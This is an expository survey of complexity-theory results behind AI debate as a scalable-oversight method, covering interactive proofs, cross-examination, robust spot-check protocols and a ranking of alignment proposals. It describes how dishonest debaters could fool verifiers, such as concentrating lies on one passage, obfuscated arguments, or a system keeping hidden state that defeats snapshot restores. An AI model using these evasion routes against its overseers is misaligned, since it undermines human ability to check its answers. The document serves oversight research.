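# Complexity-theoretic guarantees for AI debate and the assumptions behind them

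## What a proof about AI debate claims

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check by reading it. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, the judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) put the method forward because ordinary training with human feedback, in which a person reads an output and rates it, has a practical limit. That works for a short summary, but carefully reading every training example would be far too expensive for long legal contracts or large pieces of software. Researchers call the search for ways around this limit scalable oversight.

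Much of the case for debate rests on theorems from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. These theorems give conditions under which a judge with little time can reach correct verdicts on problems the judge could never solve alone.

### A debate about one pull request

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software engineering. Suppose an AI system, Alice, has written a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) that is too long and complex for anyone to review in full. A second system, Bob, reviews it and claims that one function returns the wrong value on a particular input. Alice traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right. Bob disputes one step of the trace, a call to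 a library function, claiming that the library does not behave as Alice says. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can then look up the version number.

So the judge settles a dispute about thousands of lines of code by checking one fact. This is reasonable only if both debaters played well. If Bob had missed a serious bug and challenged a harmless oddity instead, the version number would be no evidence about the rest of the code. Irving and colleagues describe all the possible arguments about a question as a huge tree and a debate as a single path through it. The path is evidence about the whole tree only because a strong opponent was ready at every fork to take the branch most damaging to the other side. Similarly, an amateur Go player cannot evaluate a professional's move, but can count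 the score at the end of a game between two professionals and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

The mathematical problem is to determine how strong the players have to be and for which questions one path can stand in for the whole tree. Solving it requires a few technical terms.

### Easy to solve, easy to check, and harder than both

Complexity theory mostly studies yes-or-no problems, such as whether a pull request meets its specification, where the input is the code and the specification. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, which a computer can easily do, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is far too many. Theorists roughly define "feasible" as polynomial time, and P is the class of problems that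 an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a logical formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. With 100 variables, trying every setting could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. But anyone who is given a setting that works can check it by plugging it in.

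PSPACE is a larger class, containing every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. To check a claim about the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a program can go through the numbers one at a time, storing only the current number and the running total. This needs very little memory, but the program must check about 10³⁰ numbers, and there is no obvious short certificate that the total is right.

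The same paper matches these classes to ways of training AI. If people can do a task themselves, they can demonstrate it for a system to imitate, which corresponds to P. If they cannot do it but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip, they can reward good attempts, which corresponds to NP. If an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice, a second system has to point it out. Alice wins if there is an answer x such that, for every objection y Bob could raise, the judge approves. In symbols this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. Objections can also be flawed, and each further reply adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, at least when the debaters have unlimited computing power.

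### One prover or two

The theory of debate grew out of interactive proofs. An interactive proof is a conversation between a powerful but untrusted prover and a weak but honest verifier. Suppose a prover says that two balls differ in colour, and the verifier is colour-blind. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they changed places. A prover who sees two colours answers correctly every time. If the balls are alike, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

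This game has the two properties that every interactive proof needs. Completeness means that if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. Soundness means that if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with some small probability.

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that the problems a polynomial-time verifier can check by asking a single prover random questions are exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result written IP = PSPACE. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, call the result surprising because it makes random questions to one prover as powerful as a game between two clever players. The proof uses algebra to turn the question into a statement about polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. A false statement almost always fails these tests.

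Two competing provers work differently. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are actually 25. The rules require Alice to split the total into the primes from 1 to 50 and the primes from 51 to 100, and the two figures have to add up. Say Alice gives 15 and 11. The true figures are 15 and 10, so Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to split the 11. However Alice splits it, the count for at least one part will be too high, and Bob can pick that part next. After at most seven splits, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 99 is prime, which the judge can reject because 99 is 9 times 11. If Alice had said 25 and split it truthfully each time, Bob would have had no false count to pick. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the same game takes 100 splits, and the judge only has to check one addition per split and test one number at the end.

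Bob does the searching in this game, so the verifier needs neither algebra nor random questions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the verifier as trusting neither prover and relying on the opposition between them. This matters for AI because competition between provers still works when some of the steps are human judgements. Shamir's method fails there because it needs the whole question in exact mathematical form.

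However, Bob can pick the right half only if he knows the true counts, which is a lot to know when there are 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems with proper incentives to debate, one of which tells the truth. Their own protocols need only one prover, but they work only in special cases, such as computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The objection about truthfulness is slightly unfair as a criticism of the theorems, which are meant to show that a debater wins by telling the truth. It is still a fair criticism of applying them, because they give no such assurance about a debater that does not play to win.

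### From the proof to an AI system

Applying the proof to AI requires matching each mathematical object to something real. The prover becomes an AI model in training. The overseer becomes a verifier, a simple algorithm that applies the rules, and a human judge, who answers the small questions the verifier passes on. The rules make up the debate protocol. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues define in the prover-estimator paper, Alice answers yes or no, she and the other debater, Bob, exchange messages, and the verifier computes a score between −1 and 1. Alice receives the score and Bob receives its negative, so one can gain only if the other loses.

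In the mathematics, the human judge is an oracle, a black box that answers any single question put to it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain that a real person has to make a judgement whenever the verifier consults the oracle, while a debater that consults it only predicts what a person would say, using what it learned in training. The theorems therefore count the verifier's questions to measure how many human judgements each debate requires.

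Finally, a winning strategy corresponds to honest behaviour, in a narrow sense of "honest". Alice is honest if she gives the true answer and supports it with true sub-claims, and Bob is honest if he challenges false sub-claims in the way the protocol prescribes. Motives don't matter, so a system that would lie whenever lying was advantageous, but has learned that lying loses debates, counts as honest for the purposes of the theorem.

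Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only", and they do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Their hope for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. Later work proves versions of the claim within a mathematical model.

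Such a theorem is always a conditional. If the problem has this form, the debaters these powers and the judge this reliability, then honest play wins. The 2023 paper makes the last part exact with two numbers, c above one half and s below it. Suppose Alice argues for "yes":

- Completeness: if the right answer is yes, an honest Alice gets the verifier to accept with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
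- Soundness: if the right answer is no and Bob is honest, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever Alice does.

In one of the paper's theorems, c is 3/5 and s is 2/5. This small gap is enough because one can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. If each debate has a 2/5 chance of a wrong verdict, the majority verdict over 101 independent debates has about a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. This improvement depends on independence, since a judge with a fixed prejudice will make the same mistake 101 times.

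The order in which the theorem introduces the players also matters. In the definition just given, a single honest strategy works against every opponent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a newer protocol and contrasts it with prover-estimator debate. In prover-estimator debate, some Bob wins against each dishonest Alice, but his winning strategy may depend on Alice in complicated ways. Both papers call their result soundness, but the newer result is stronger, and Li and colleagues expect it to be easier to train for.

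### Four things to check

Anyone who wants to rely on one of these theorems has to check the form of the problem, the computing power of the debaters, the judge, and the training, which the following sections cover in that order. Every protocol needs these checks. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes every debate protocol up to and including prover-estimator debate as insufficient in at least some way.

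The form of the problem determines which theorem applies, if any. The 2023 protocols need a debater who can write out reasoning that a patient human could, in principle, check from end to end. The protocol of Li and colleagues does not require the full reasoning to be written out, but it needs an argument whose conclusion does not depend on just a few of its parts. Their example is a claim that holds if most of the published papers in a field support it. If two thirds do, a few bad papers do not change the conclusion, but if only 50 out of 99 do, one bad paper overturns it, and the protocol will not accept the argument even if all 50 papers are sound.

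Bob needs enough computing power to find the flaw in a false argument, even if he knows there is one. The original theorem assumes unlimited computing power, which lets him find it. Real systems have limits, and a false argument can contain an error that neither debater can feasibly locate. The debaters also have to be roughly matched, since an Alice much stronger than Bob may get away with lies that he cannot refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both roles, which addresses the mismatch but not the problem of errors neither debater can find.

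Most of the proofs treat the oracle's answers as the standard of truth, but real judges have biases. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Even a debate that narrows a dispute perfectly can end on a question that the judge gets wrong.

The theorems cover training less than any other condition. They show that a winning strategy exists, but Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that this does not mean a learning system will find it. A system that finds the strategy also may not keep using it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so the first to start lying again wins.

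*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines four things a developer would have to establish before trusting a debate-trained system to do AI research inside a company. First, training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could do much better by playing differently. Second, the system rarely gives wrong answers in such a state. Third, the error rate stays low once the system is in use. Fourth, a few errors would do no serious harm in that setting. A debate theorem addresses only the second claim, and even then it needs a judge who is reliable enough on the questions that actually come up. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make the whole argument convincingly.

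## Stating a question as a computation that consults a human

A debate theorem applies to a task only after someone has written the task as a plan, an input x and a human-judgement oracle O. The theory calls the plan a machine M, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think of it as a set of rules and instructions in ordinary language. The plan can consult the oracle at any step, asking one question at a time and getting back a yes or no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let O cover other outside sources, such as search results or sensor readings. The correct answer to the task is the plan's output if the oracle answers every question the plan asks. This output is written Mᴼ(x), with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

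### A literature review as a program

A companion essay to the 2023 paper, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, works through an example. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and writes a plan:

- Search the literature for studies of the question.
- Throw out any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
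- Combine the results with a standard statistical model, then look for reasons why the studies differ.

The input x is the existing scientific literature. A computer can do the statistics, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement, so the plan has to query the oracle. If the search finds 1,000 studies, the plan needs about 1,000 queries of the form "Does study 417 have a clear methodological flaw?" A language model could follow the plan by predicting what an expert would say each time. But there would be little reason to trust the result without checking the predictions, and checking them all would take 1,000 expert judgements to produce one training example. A debate protocol is meant to reach the same answer with only a handful of expert judgements.

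If the researcher has no plan, the AI system can propose one with a step-by-step justification. The researcher's M then shrinks to a short instruction to check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then carry the plan out. This is the NP of the previous section with a human consulted during the checking. People don't have to know how to solve the problem, but they have to know how they would check a solution if they had unlimited patience.

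### Questions that do not fit

"Correct" here means correct according to the plan. If the researcher's criteria for excluding studies are bad, a perfect debate will faithfully reproduce a bad review. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the 2018 and the 2023 papers, states the assumption plainly: running M in full would give a safe answer, and the only trouble is that M is too expensive to run in full. Elsewhere Irving describes debate as a way of speeding up the evaluation of a huge computation, and points out that systematic human bias can spoil the computation before anyone gets round to speeding it up. (A later section deals with errors by the judge.)

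Some questions have no agreed procedure for answering them. Two historians asked whether the French Revolution was inevitable might write down reasonable procedures that give opposite outputs, and the theorems would apply equally well to both procedures. Chen and colleagues list a related gap among their open problems. In their model, the verifier has a description of the computation but is too weak to run it, whereas people may want to train AI systems on tasks for which they have no such description.

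Another worry is that an AI system's reasoning won't break down into steps that a person can judge. The companion essay answers with the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so a human-judgeable version of that reasoning should be at most polynomially longer. The essay concedes that this can still be too long to be practical. If the length is squared, a million steps become a trillion. A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data whose human-readable justification is about as long as the data.

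I would not lean on the thesis even where the slowdown is small.

 A person could check every multiplication inside a neural network, one at a time, and would learn only that the network ran properly. That is no evidence that its answer about caffeine is right. The essay's own remedy is a second oracle, which stands for what the debaters know and the judge doesn't. It brings in the problem of obfuscated arguments, which has its own section. (If learned knowledge, and not computation, is an AI system's main advantage, the gap gets wider still, a point for the section on training.)

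A standard method recovers a long answer one bit at a time through yes-or-no questions, provided there is a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. To find an acceptable contract, for example, the first question is whether one exists whose first bit is 1. The second is whether one exists that has the first bit just found and a second bit of 1. A contract of 10,000 bits takes 10,000 such questions. The question "Which of these two contracts is better?" can be handled only after someone has defined a procedure for comparing them.

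A borderline question may also have no correct answer in this framework. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for a judge who answers the same question differently on different days, and they require the plan to output the right answer with probability above two thirds. Neither answer meets that requirement if the plan outputs "yes" half the time.

### Why the proofs have to relativise

The classical theorems about interactive proofs need the code of the computation, and nobody has the code of a human judge. Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE shows where this matters. It writes true as 1 and false as 0, then replaces "x and y" with the product xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). For zeros and ones, these formulas agree with ordinary logic. But they also accept other numbers, so "x and y" at x = 3 and y = 5 comes out as 15. The proof's random tests depend on this, because two different polynomials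 of low degree agree at very few points. (The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, such as the remainders after division by a large prime.)

Suppose the formula includes a call to the expert on study methods. A computer stores the question about study 417 as a string of zeros and ones. To run Shamir's test, the verifier needs the expert's answer to a string made up of the numbers 3, 5 and 12, which doesn't encode any question.

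The PCP theorem has the same problem. It shows how to rewrite any solution that a computer can check in polynomial time so that a verifier can get real evidence of its correctness by reading only three randomly chosen bits. The rewriting uses the code of the checking procedure, so it doesn't work if the procedure includes a person.

Neither theorem holds in general for computations that consult a black box. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) reviews the history. In 1994 Chang and colleagues proved that IP and PSPACE differ, with probability 1, when all the machines involved can consult a random oracle, which answers each new question as if by coin toss and gives the same answer if the question is repeated. The same year Fortnow constructed a black box for which the PCP theorem fails. With that box, for any fixed power of n, some NP problem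 has no proof that a verifier can check by reading only that many bits.

A proof relativises if it still holds when all parties can consult the same black box, whatever the box contains. AISI's alignment team, quoted by Chen and colleagues, argues that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because people can question a human judge but cannot write the judge down as a circuit or extend the judge's opinions to a finite field. This is a rule of thumb, since the older, non-relativising methods still work for tasks that people can state entirely in code. A result that relativises may also not be useful, because treating human judgement as a black box accounts for the limits of people but not those of machines.

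Debate still works when the computation consults a human. The prime-counting game ends with a question about one number, and it would work just as well if it ended with a question for a human about a study's methods.

### What a lone prover cannot do

Barbara and colleagues proved that, in general, no protocol can succeed with only one prover and no algebra. For every time limit t, there is a computation of about t steps with a random oracle that no verifier can check by asking a number of questions that grows more slowly than t. Letting the prover and verifier converse doesn't help, and neither does assuming that a cheating prover has limited computing power.

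As a simplified case, suppose the plan asks about all 1,000 studies and outputs whether the number of flawed ones is even, so every answer affects the output. The true number is odd, and Alice wants to claim it is even. She picks one study at random, pretends that the expert's verdict on it is the opposite of the real one, and otherwise does exactly what an honest prover would do. If the verifier asks the expert about 100 studies, there is a 10 per cent chance that the altered one is among them. If it isn't, the verifier sees exactly what an honest Alice would have shown if the number really were even.

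So the verifier's chance of accepting can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the true claim and the false one. A protocol that accepts true claims at least two thirds of the time and false ones at most one third of the time needs a difference of at least 33⅓ points, so the verifier must ask at least 334 questions. To reduce both error rates to 1 per cent, it must ask 980.

With Bob there, one question is enough. Alice writes out her 1,000 verdicts, Bob points to the altered one, and the expert looks at that study.

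Bob's help depends on the extra assumption that the opponent of a false claim is honest and able to find the error. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, describe this as one way around the impossibility. Another is to assume that the computation tolerates some wrong answers. They add a third, in which the oracle attaches a cryptographic signature to every answer, so that anyone can confirm the answer is genuine without asking again. A physician, for example, would sign each judgement about a patient's records. This works for every computation, but the physician has to give all the answers before signing them, so it saves no human judgement the first time through. Signing suits a database or a laboratory better than training, where the debaters are supposed to predict human answers without collecting them.

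### Spot-checking a robust computation

Chen and colleagues choose to tolerate wrong answers because they distrust the assumption about Bob. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) also object that debate in effect puts a powerful AI system on the verifier's side, even though people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any of their systems.

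Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output, whatever the input. With 1,000 questions and ε = 0.05, any 50 answers could be wrong without affecting the result. Sometimes later questions depend on earlier answers. The definition then follows the consequences of each change, so the plan carries on from the altered answer and asks whatever questions come up next. (Robustness is a special case of fractional block sensitivity, which a later section covers.)

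The simplest of their protocols for robust computations goes like this:

1. Alice runs the plan and lists every question and answer. She sends the verifier a cryptographic hash of the list, a short fingerprint that prevents her from changing it later.
2. She proves that the plan, given the answers on her list, outputs "yes". This step involves no human judgement, because the answers are already on the list, so a classical proof method works.
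3. The verifier picks entries at random, Alice reveals them, and the human answers those questions to see whether Alice's answers match.

If the right output is "no", a list that leads to "yes" must have more than a fraction ε of its answers wrong. The chance that q randomly chosen answers are all correct is at most (1 − ε)^q. Chen and colleagues set q = 2/ε, which makes this chance less than 14 per cent. For ε = 0.05 that is 40 questions, whether the list has 1,000 entries or a million.

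They prove four results. In the table, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^(−σ), and the counts omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Questions to the human | Cheating provers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on another's answer | σ/ε | Any |
| Robust, questions come in d successive levels | σd/ε | Any |
| Robust, with cryptography | 1/ε | Polynomial-time only |
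| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | Polynomial-time only |

In the first two protocols, the verifier's own computing time grows with the size of the plan. Guan and colleagues avoid both this growth and the cryptography by using the fact that the prover is a computer program. The verifier saves a snapshot of the AI system's state just after it has worked out its list, asks for one entry, and restores the snapshot before asking for another. Alice has no memory of the earlier questions, so she can't adapt her answers to them. The human still answers only about 1/ε questions, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere that the verifier does not restore.

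Guan and colleagues also tested the protocol with an image classifier standing in for the human. The classifier guessed a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and the largest computation consulted it about 67 million times. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, with an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. By the formula above, this is possible only if roughly 30 per cent of the answers must be wrong to produce a false result. The experiment gives no evidence that real tasks tolerate so many wrong answers.

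### When one question is enough

The low-degree result assumes that a polynomial O of low degree gives the oracle's answers, instead of requiring a robust computation. Alice commits to a polynomial G, where G(i) encodes the plan's i-th question, and a polynomial F, where F(i) is the answer. If she is honest, F(z) equals O(G(z)) at every point z, since O is a polynomial too. The verifier picks a random point u, asks the oracle about G(u), and compares its answer with F(u).

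If Alice has lied anywhere, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at no more than S × d points, where S is the size of the computation and d is the degree of the oracle. If S is a million, d is a hundred and the field has 2¹²⁸ elements, the probability that a lie goes undetected is below one in 10³⁰.

However, the oracle has to answer at every point of the field, and a random G(u) is almost never a real question. This obstacle stopped Shamir's proof. A database doesn't have the problem, because a standard construction extends its entries to a polynomial. For a human judge, someone would have to find a polynomial that reproduces the judge's answers, and the guarantee would then apply to the polynomial. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

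### Which human judgements are robust

Robustness is a more natural requirement when people give the answers. Chen and colleagues argue that human judgement is error-prone anyway, so an output that depends on a few answers wouldn't mean much. This is reasonable for a question like whether most of a large literature supports a claim. It is much less so for their own opening example, a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one passage is wrong, a lying Alice needs to change only one answer to hide it, and spot-checks will probably miss the change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that lost millions over a misplaced comma. The pull request in the previous section is similar, since one serious bug is enough reason to reject it.

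Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make more tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. In its simplest form this doesn't work. Suppose the verifier's plan is to ask about each of 1,000 passages nine times, for 9,000 answers in total. Alice can reverse the verdict on one passage by changing five of its nine answers, or about 0.06 per cent of the total. Without repetition she would have to change one answer in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent, so repetition makes the computation slightly less robust. Repetition protects against a judge's occasional random errors, but Alice can concentrate her lies on a single passage. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a subtler kind of redundancy would do better.

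The original definition requires robustness on every input, so even a majority vote can fail it, because some inputs are nearly tied. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input at hand, so a majority vote over a lopsided literature qualifies even if the same vote would fail on a divided one. But someone still has to know that the literature is lopsided. Both theorems assume robustness, and if that assumption is wrong, the verifier can accept a false answer without any sign of error.

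Debate handles the contract and the pull request, where a single answer can determine the outcome, but only if Bob can find that answer and the judge gets it right.

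## Debate between debaters with unlimited computing power

The original theorem about AI debate puts no limit on what Alice and Bob can compute. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many moves gives the right answer. Conversely, every problem that such debates can decide is in PSPACE.

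### Halving a long computation

The prime-counting game splits a range of numbers in two, and the same trick works on time. Suppose a program starts in a known state and runs for 2²⁰ steps, which is 1,048,576, or about a million. (A state is everything in the program's memory at one moment.) Alice announces the state it ends in. The judge can check any single step but has no time to run them all, so the debate goes like this:

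1. Alice gives the state at the midpoint, step 524,288.
2. Bob picks the half he disputes. Either the start doesn't lead to Alice's midpoint, or her midpoint doesn't lead to her end.
3. They do the same with the half that Bob picked, and carry on until the disputed stretch is one step long.

This takes 20 rounds, and then the judge runs the one remaining step.

If Alice's final state is false, Bob wins by comparing each midpoint state she gives with the true state at that step. He picks the first half if the midpoint is false and the second half if it is true, so the disputed stretch always begins with a true state and ends with a false one. Say Alice's states are right up to step 700,000 and wrong from then on. Her midpoint is right, so Bob picks the second half. Her state at step 786,432 is wrong, so he picks the stretch before it, and her state at step 655,360 is right, so he picks the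 stretch after it. After three rounds, the dispute covers 131,072 steps. Changing her answers between rounds doesn't help Alice, because Bob compares each one with the true history. Eventually she has to claim that a single step turns a true state into a false one, and the judge can check that it doesn't.

If Alice's final state is true, she gives true midpoints and every step Bob could pick checks out.

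Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so 2¹⁰⁰ steps take 100 rounds. The limit is memory, since each midpoint is a full copy of the program's state. A program with S bits of memory has roughly 2^S possible states. If it returns to an earlier state, it loops forever, so a program that finishes does so within about 2^S steps. The debate then needs about S rounds with about S bits in each, which is polynomial whenever S is. Debate can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE. The protocol also relativises, since the last step can be a question to a person.

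The rules have to allow enough rounds. After ten rounds, a dispute that began with about a million steps still covers 1,024 of them. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge should reward a debater for saying that a question is too hard to settle in the time allowed, but only if the debater can defend this claim against the opponent. Without that condition, a debater could win every debate by saying the question is too hard.

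A more serious restriction is that each state must determine the next. If the program tosses a coin at every step, Alice can claim that a million tosses in a row came up heads. Each step is plausible, so Bob has no false half to pick. Writing all the coin tosses into the question beforehand makes the program deterministic, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially when small changes in the simulated process have large effects. The 2023 protocols, described in a later section, handle randomness differently.

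### Why debate stops at PSPACE

Conversely, any problem that debate can decide is in PSPACE. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) give the argument in a footnote to *Writeup*, a report on debate research at OpenAI. A program can determine who wins a debate under perfect play by trying every possible line of moves, one at a time, and backing up whenever a line ends. This may take exponential time, but the program only has to store the current line, which is no longer than a transcript.

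The mathematics is much older than AI debate. In 1981, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer showed that machines that alternate between "there is a move" and "for every reply" can decide in polynomial time exactly what ordinary machines can decide with polynomial memory. In 1997, Feige and Kilian studied two competing provers with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that Feige and Kilian's protocols for PSPACE need fewer rounds than standard interactive proofs. But these protocols rely on algebra and don't relativise.

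### Questioning copies of Alice

Halving fails when the program's memory is too large to write out. Alice can then only describe the state at the midpoint, and her description may fit many different states.

Barnes and colleagues ran into the same problem when people debated physics puzzles. In one puzzle, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but water spills only if the total displacement, including that of the air, increases. The dishonest debater could defend whichever part of the argument the opponent attacked by choosing the meaning that made that part true.

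Their remedy, cross-examination, lets Bob question copies of Alice as she was when she made the statement. Much like the restored snapshots in Guan and colleagues' protocol, the copies don't know what has happened since, so a copy asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air can't tell which part of the argument Bob plans to attack. If the copies agree on a meaning, Bob attacks the part that is false under that meaning. If they disagree, he shows the judge both answers.

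In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if its "yes" answers have proofs, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ exams and a short program that checks whether any two of them share a student. The problem is to decide whether all the exams can fit into three time slots without a clash. A clash-free timetable would prove that they can, but it would be too long for anyone to write out or read.

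With cross-examination, Alice doesn't have to write out the timetable. Bob names two exams that share a student, and the verifier asks one copy of Alice for the first exam's slot and a separate copy for the second's. If a valid timetable exists, an honest Alice answers from it and the slots always differ. If none exists, any fixed set of answers must put some pair of clashing exams in the same slot, and a Bob with unlimited computing power can find that pair. The copies have to be separate because an Alice who saw both exams could name two different slots. Random answers don't help her, since Bob can ask several copies about the same exam and show that they disagree.

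Barnes and colleagues had doubts about the game itself. A dishonest Alice wants to agree with her own copies while staying unpredictable to Bob, who is also a copy of her. They compare this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they make the same move. They think that cross-examination may have no equilibrium at all. If so, it isn't clear what "optimal play" means, and the NEXP result is on weaker ground than the PSPACE theorem. (A later section covers cross-examination between debaters with limited computing power.)

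### Hubinger's ranking of alignment proposals

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) applies the same analysis to other proposals for supervising AI systems. Several start from amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by passing sub-questions to a model, and the model then trains on the person's answers. In approval-based amplification, the person instead scores the model's answers with the model's help. In recursive reward modelling, people use models to help them evaluate the next model. Market making uses one model to predict what a person will end up believing and another to look for arguments that would change the prediction.

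Hubinger revised the list later that month in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. (HCH is the idealised end point of amplification, a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on.) The revised ranking is:

| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
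| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Amplification, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | "Yes" answers checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by a program that always finishes, however long it takes | Amplification and market making with pointers |

Pointers are references to texts of any length, which the person can follow a piece at a time without reading the whole.

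Amplification reaches EXP because a very long computation breaks down into short questions. To find the contents of one memory cell at step one million, the person needs only a few facts about step 999,999, which they ask the model for. Answering those questions takes a few facts about step 999,998, and so on back to the start. Even with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a step number is only about 100 bits long, so every question stays short enough to read. Irving and colleagues had placed amplification at PSPACE because they assumed that the chain of questions was only polynomially long.

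The ranking depends on strong assumptions. Hubinger treats the person as a polynomial-time algorithm that we can choose, lets the person consult the model during training, and assumes that the model has unlimited computing power and performs optimally on its training objective. The results are also only lower bounds, so a proposal could be stronger than its place in the table, except for plain debate, where the backtracking argument rules this out.

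In the comments on the first post, one reader objected that people can solve small satisfiability puzzles but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although the first problem is NP-complete and the second is in P. Another argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so safety arguments about optimal models do not show that real models are safe. The reply was that it is still useful to know what happens at the optimum, just as engineers trust a learning algorithm more if it provably converges with unlimited data. That is a fair reason to do the analysis, but the ranking is a poor guide to choosing a method, because the larger the class a proposal reaches, the further its optimal model is from anything a developer could train.

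### How little the verifier has to read

Debate also takes people's time. If the program in the halving game has 1,000 bits of memory, the 20 midpoints come to 20,000 bits, and the judge may have to read all of them. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked how much of this reading is necessary. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript together, that the judge must read to be sure of the right verdict when one debater is honest. The transcript can be any length.

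Their basic bound is for circuits. A circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one. If a circuit with s gates computes the function, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. Alice argues that the output is 0 and Bob that it is 1:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose value, he says, doesn't follow from its two inputs. It takes log₂(s) bits to name one gate out of s.
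3. The verifier reads the name, then reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which is three more bits.

Bob wins if the gate is wrong, or if he names the output gate and Alice has written 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the true output is 0, an honest Alice writes the true values, so every gate's value follows from its inputs and Bob has nothing to point to. Now suppose the true output is 1. If every value on Alice's list followed from its inputs, all the values would be true, including a 1 at the output. So the list must contain either a wrong gate or a 1 at the output, and Bob points to it.

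The verifier reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits for a circuit with 2²⁰ (about a million) gates, and 33 bits for a circuit a thousand times larger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this technique cross-examination too, but it doesn't need separate copies of Alice because she has written down all her answers.

The same trick works on the verifier of any other debate. The debaters hold the original debate, Alice writes out the verifier's whole calculation of the verdict, and Bob points to a wrong step. A polynomial-time verifier corresponds to a circuit with a polynomial number of gates, so the verifier now reads only O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n, where n is the length of the input.

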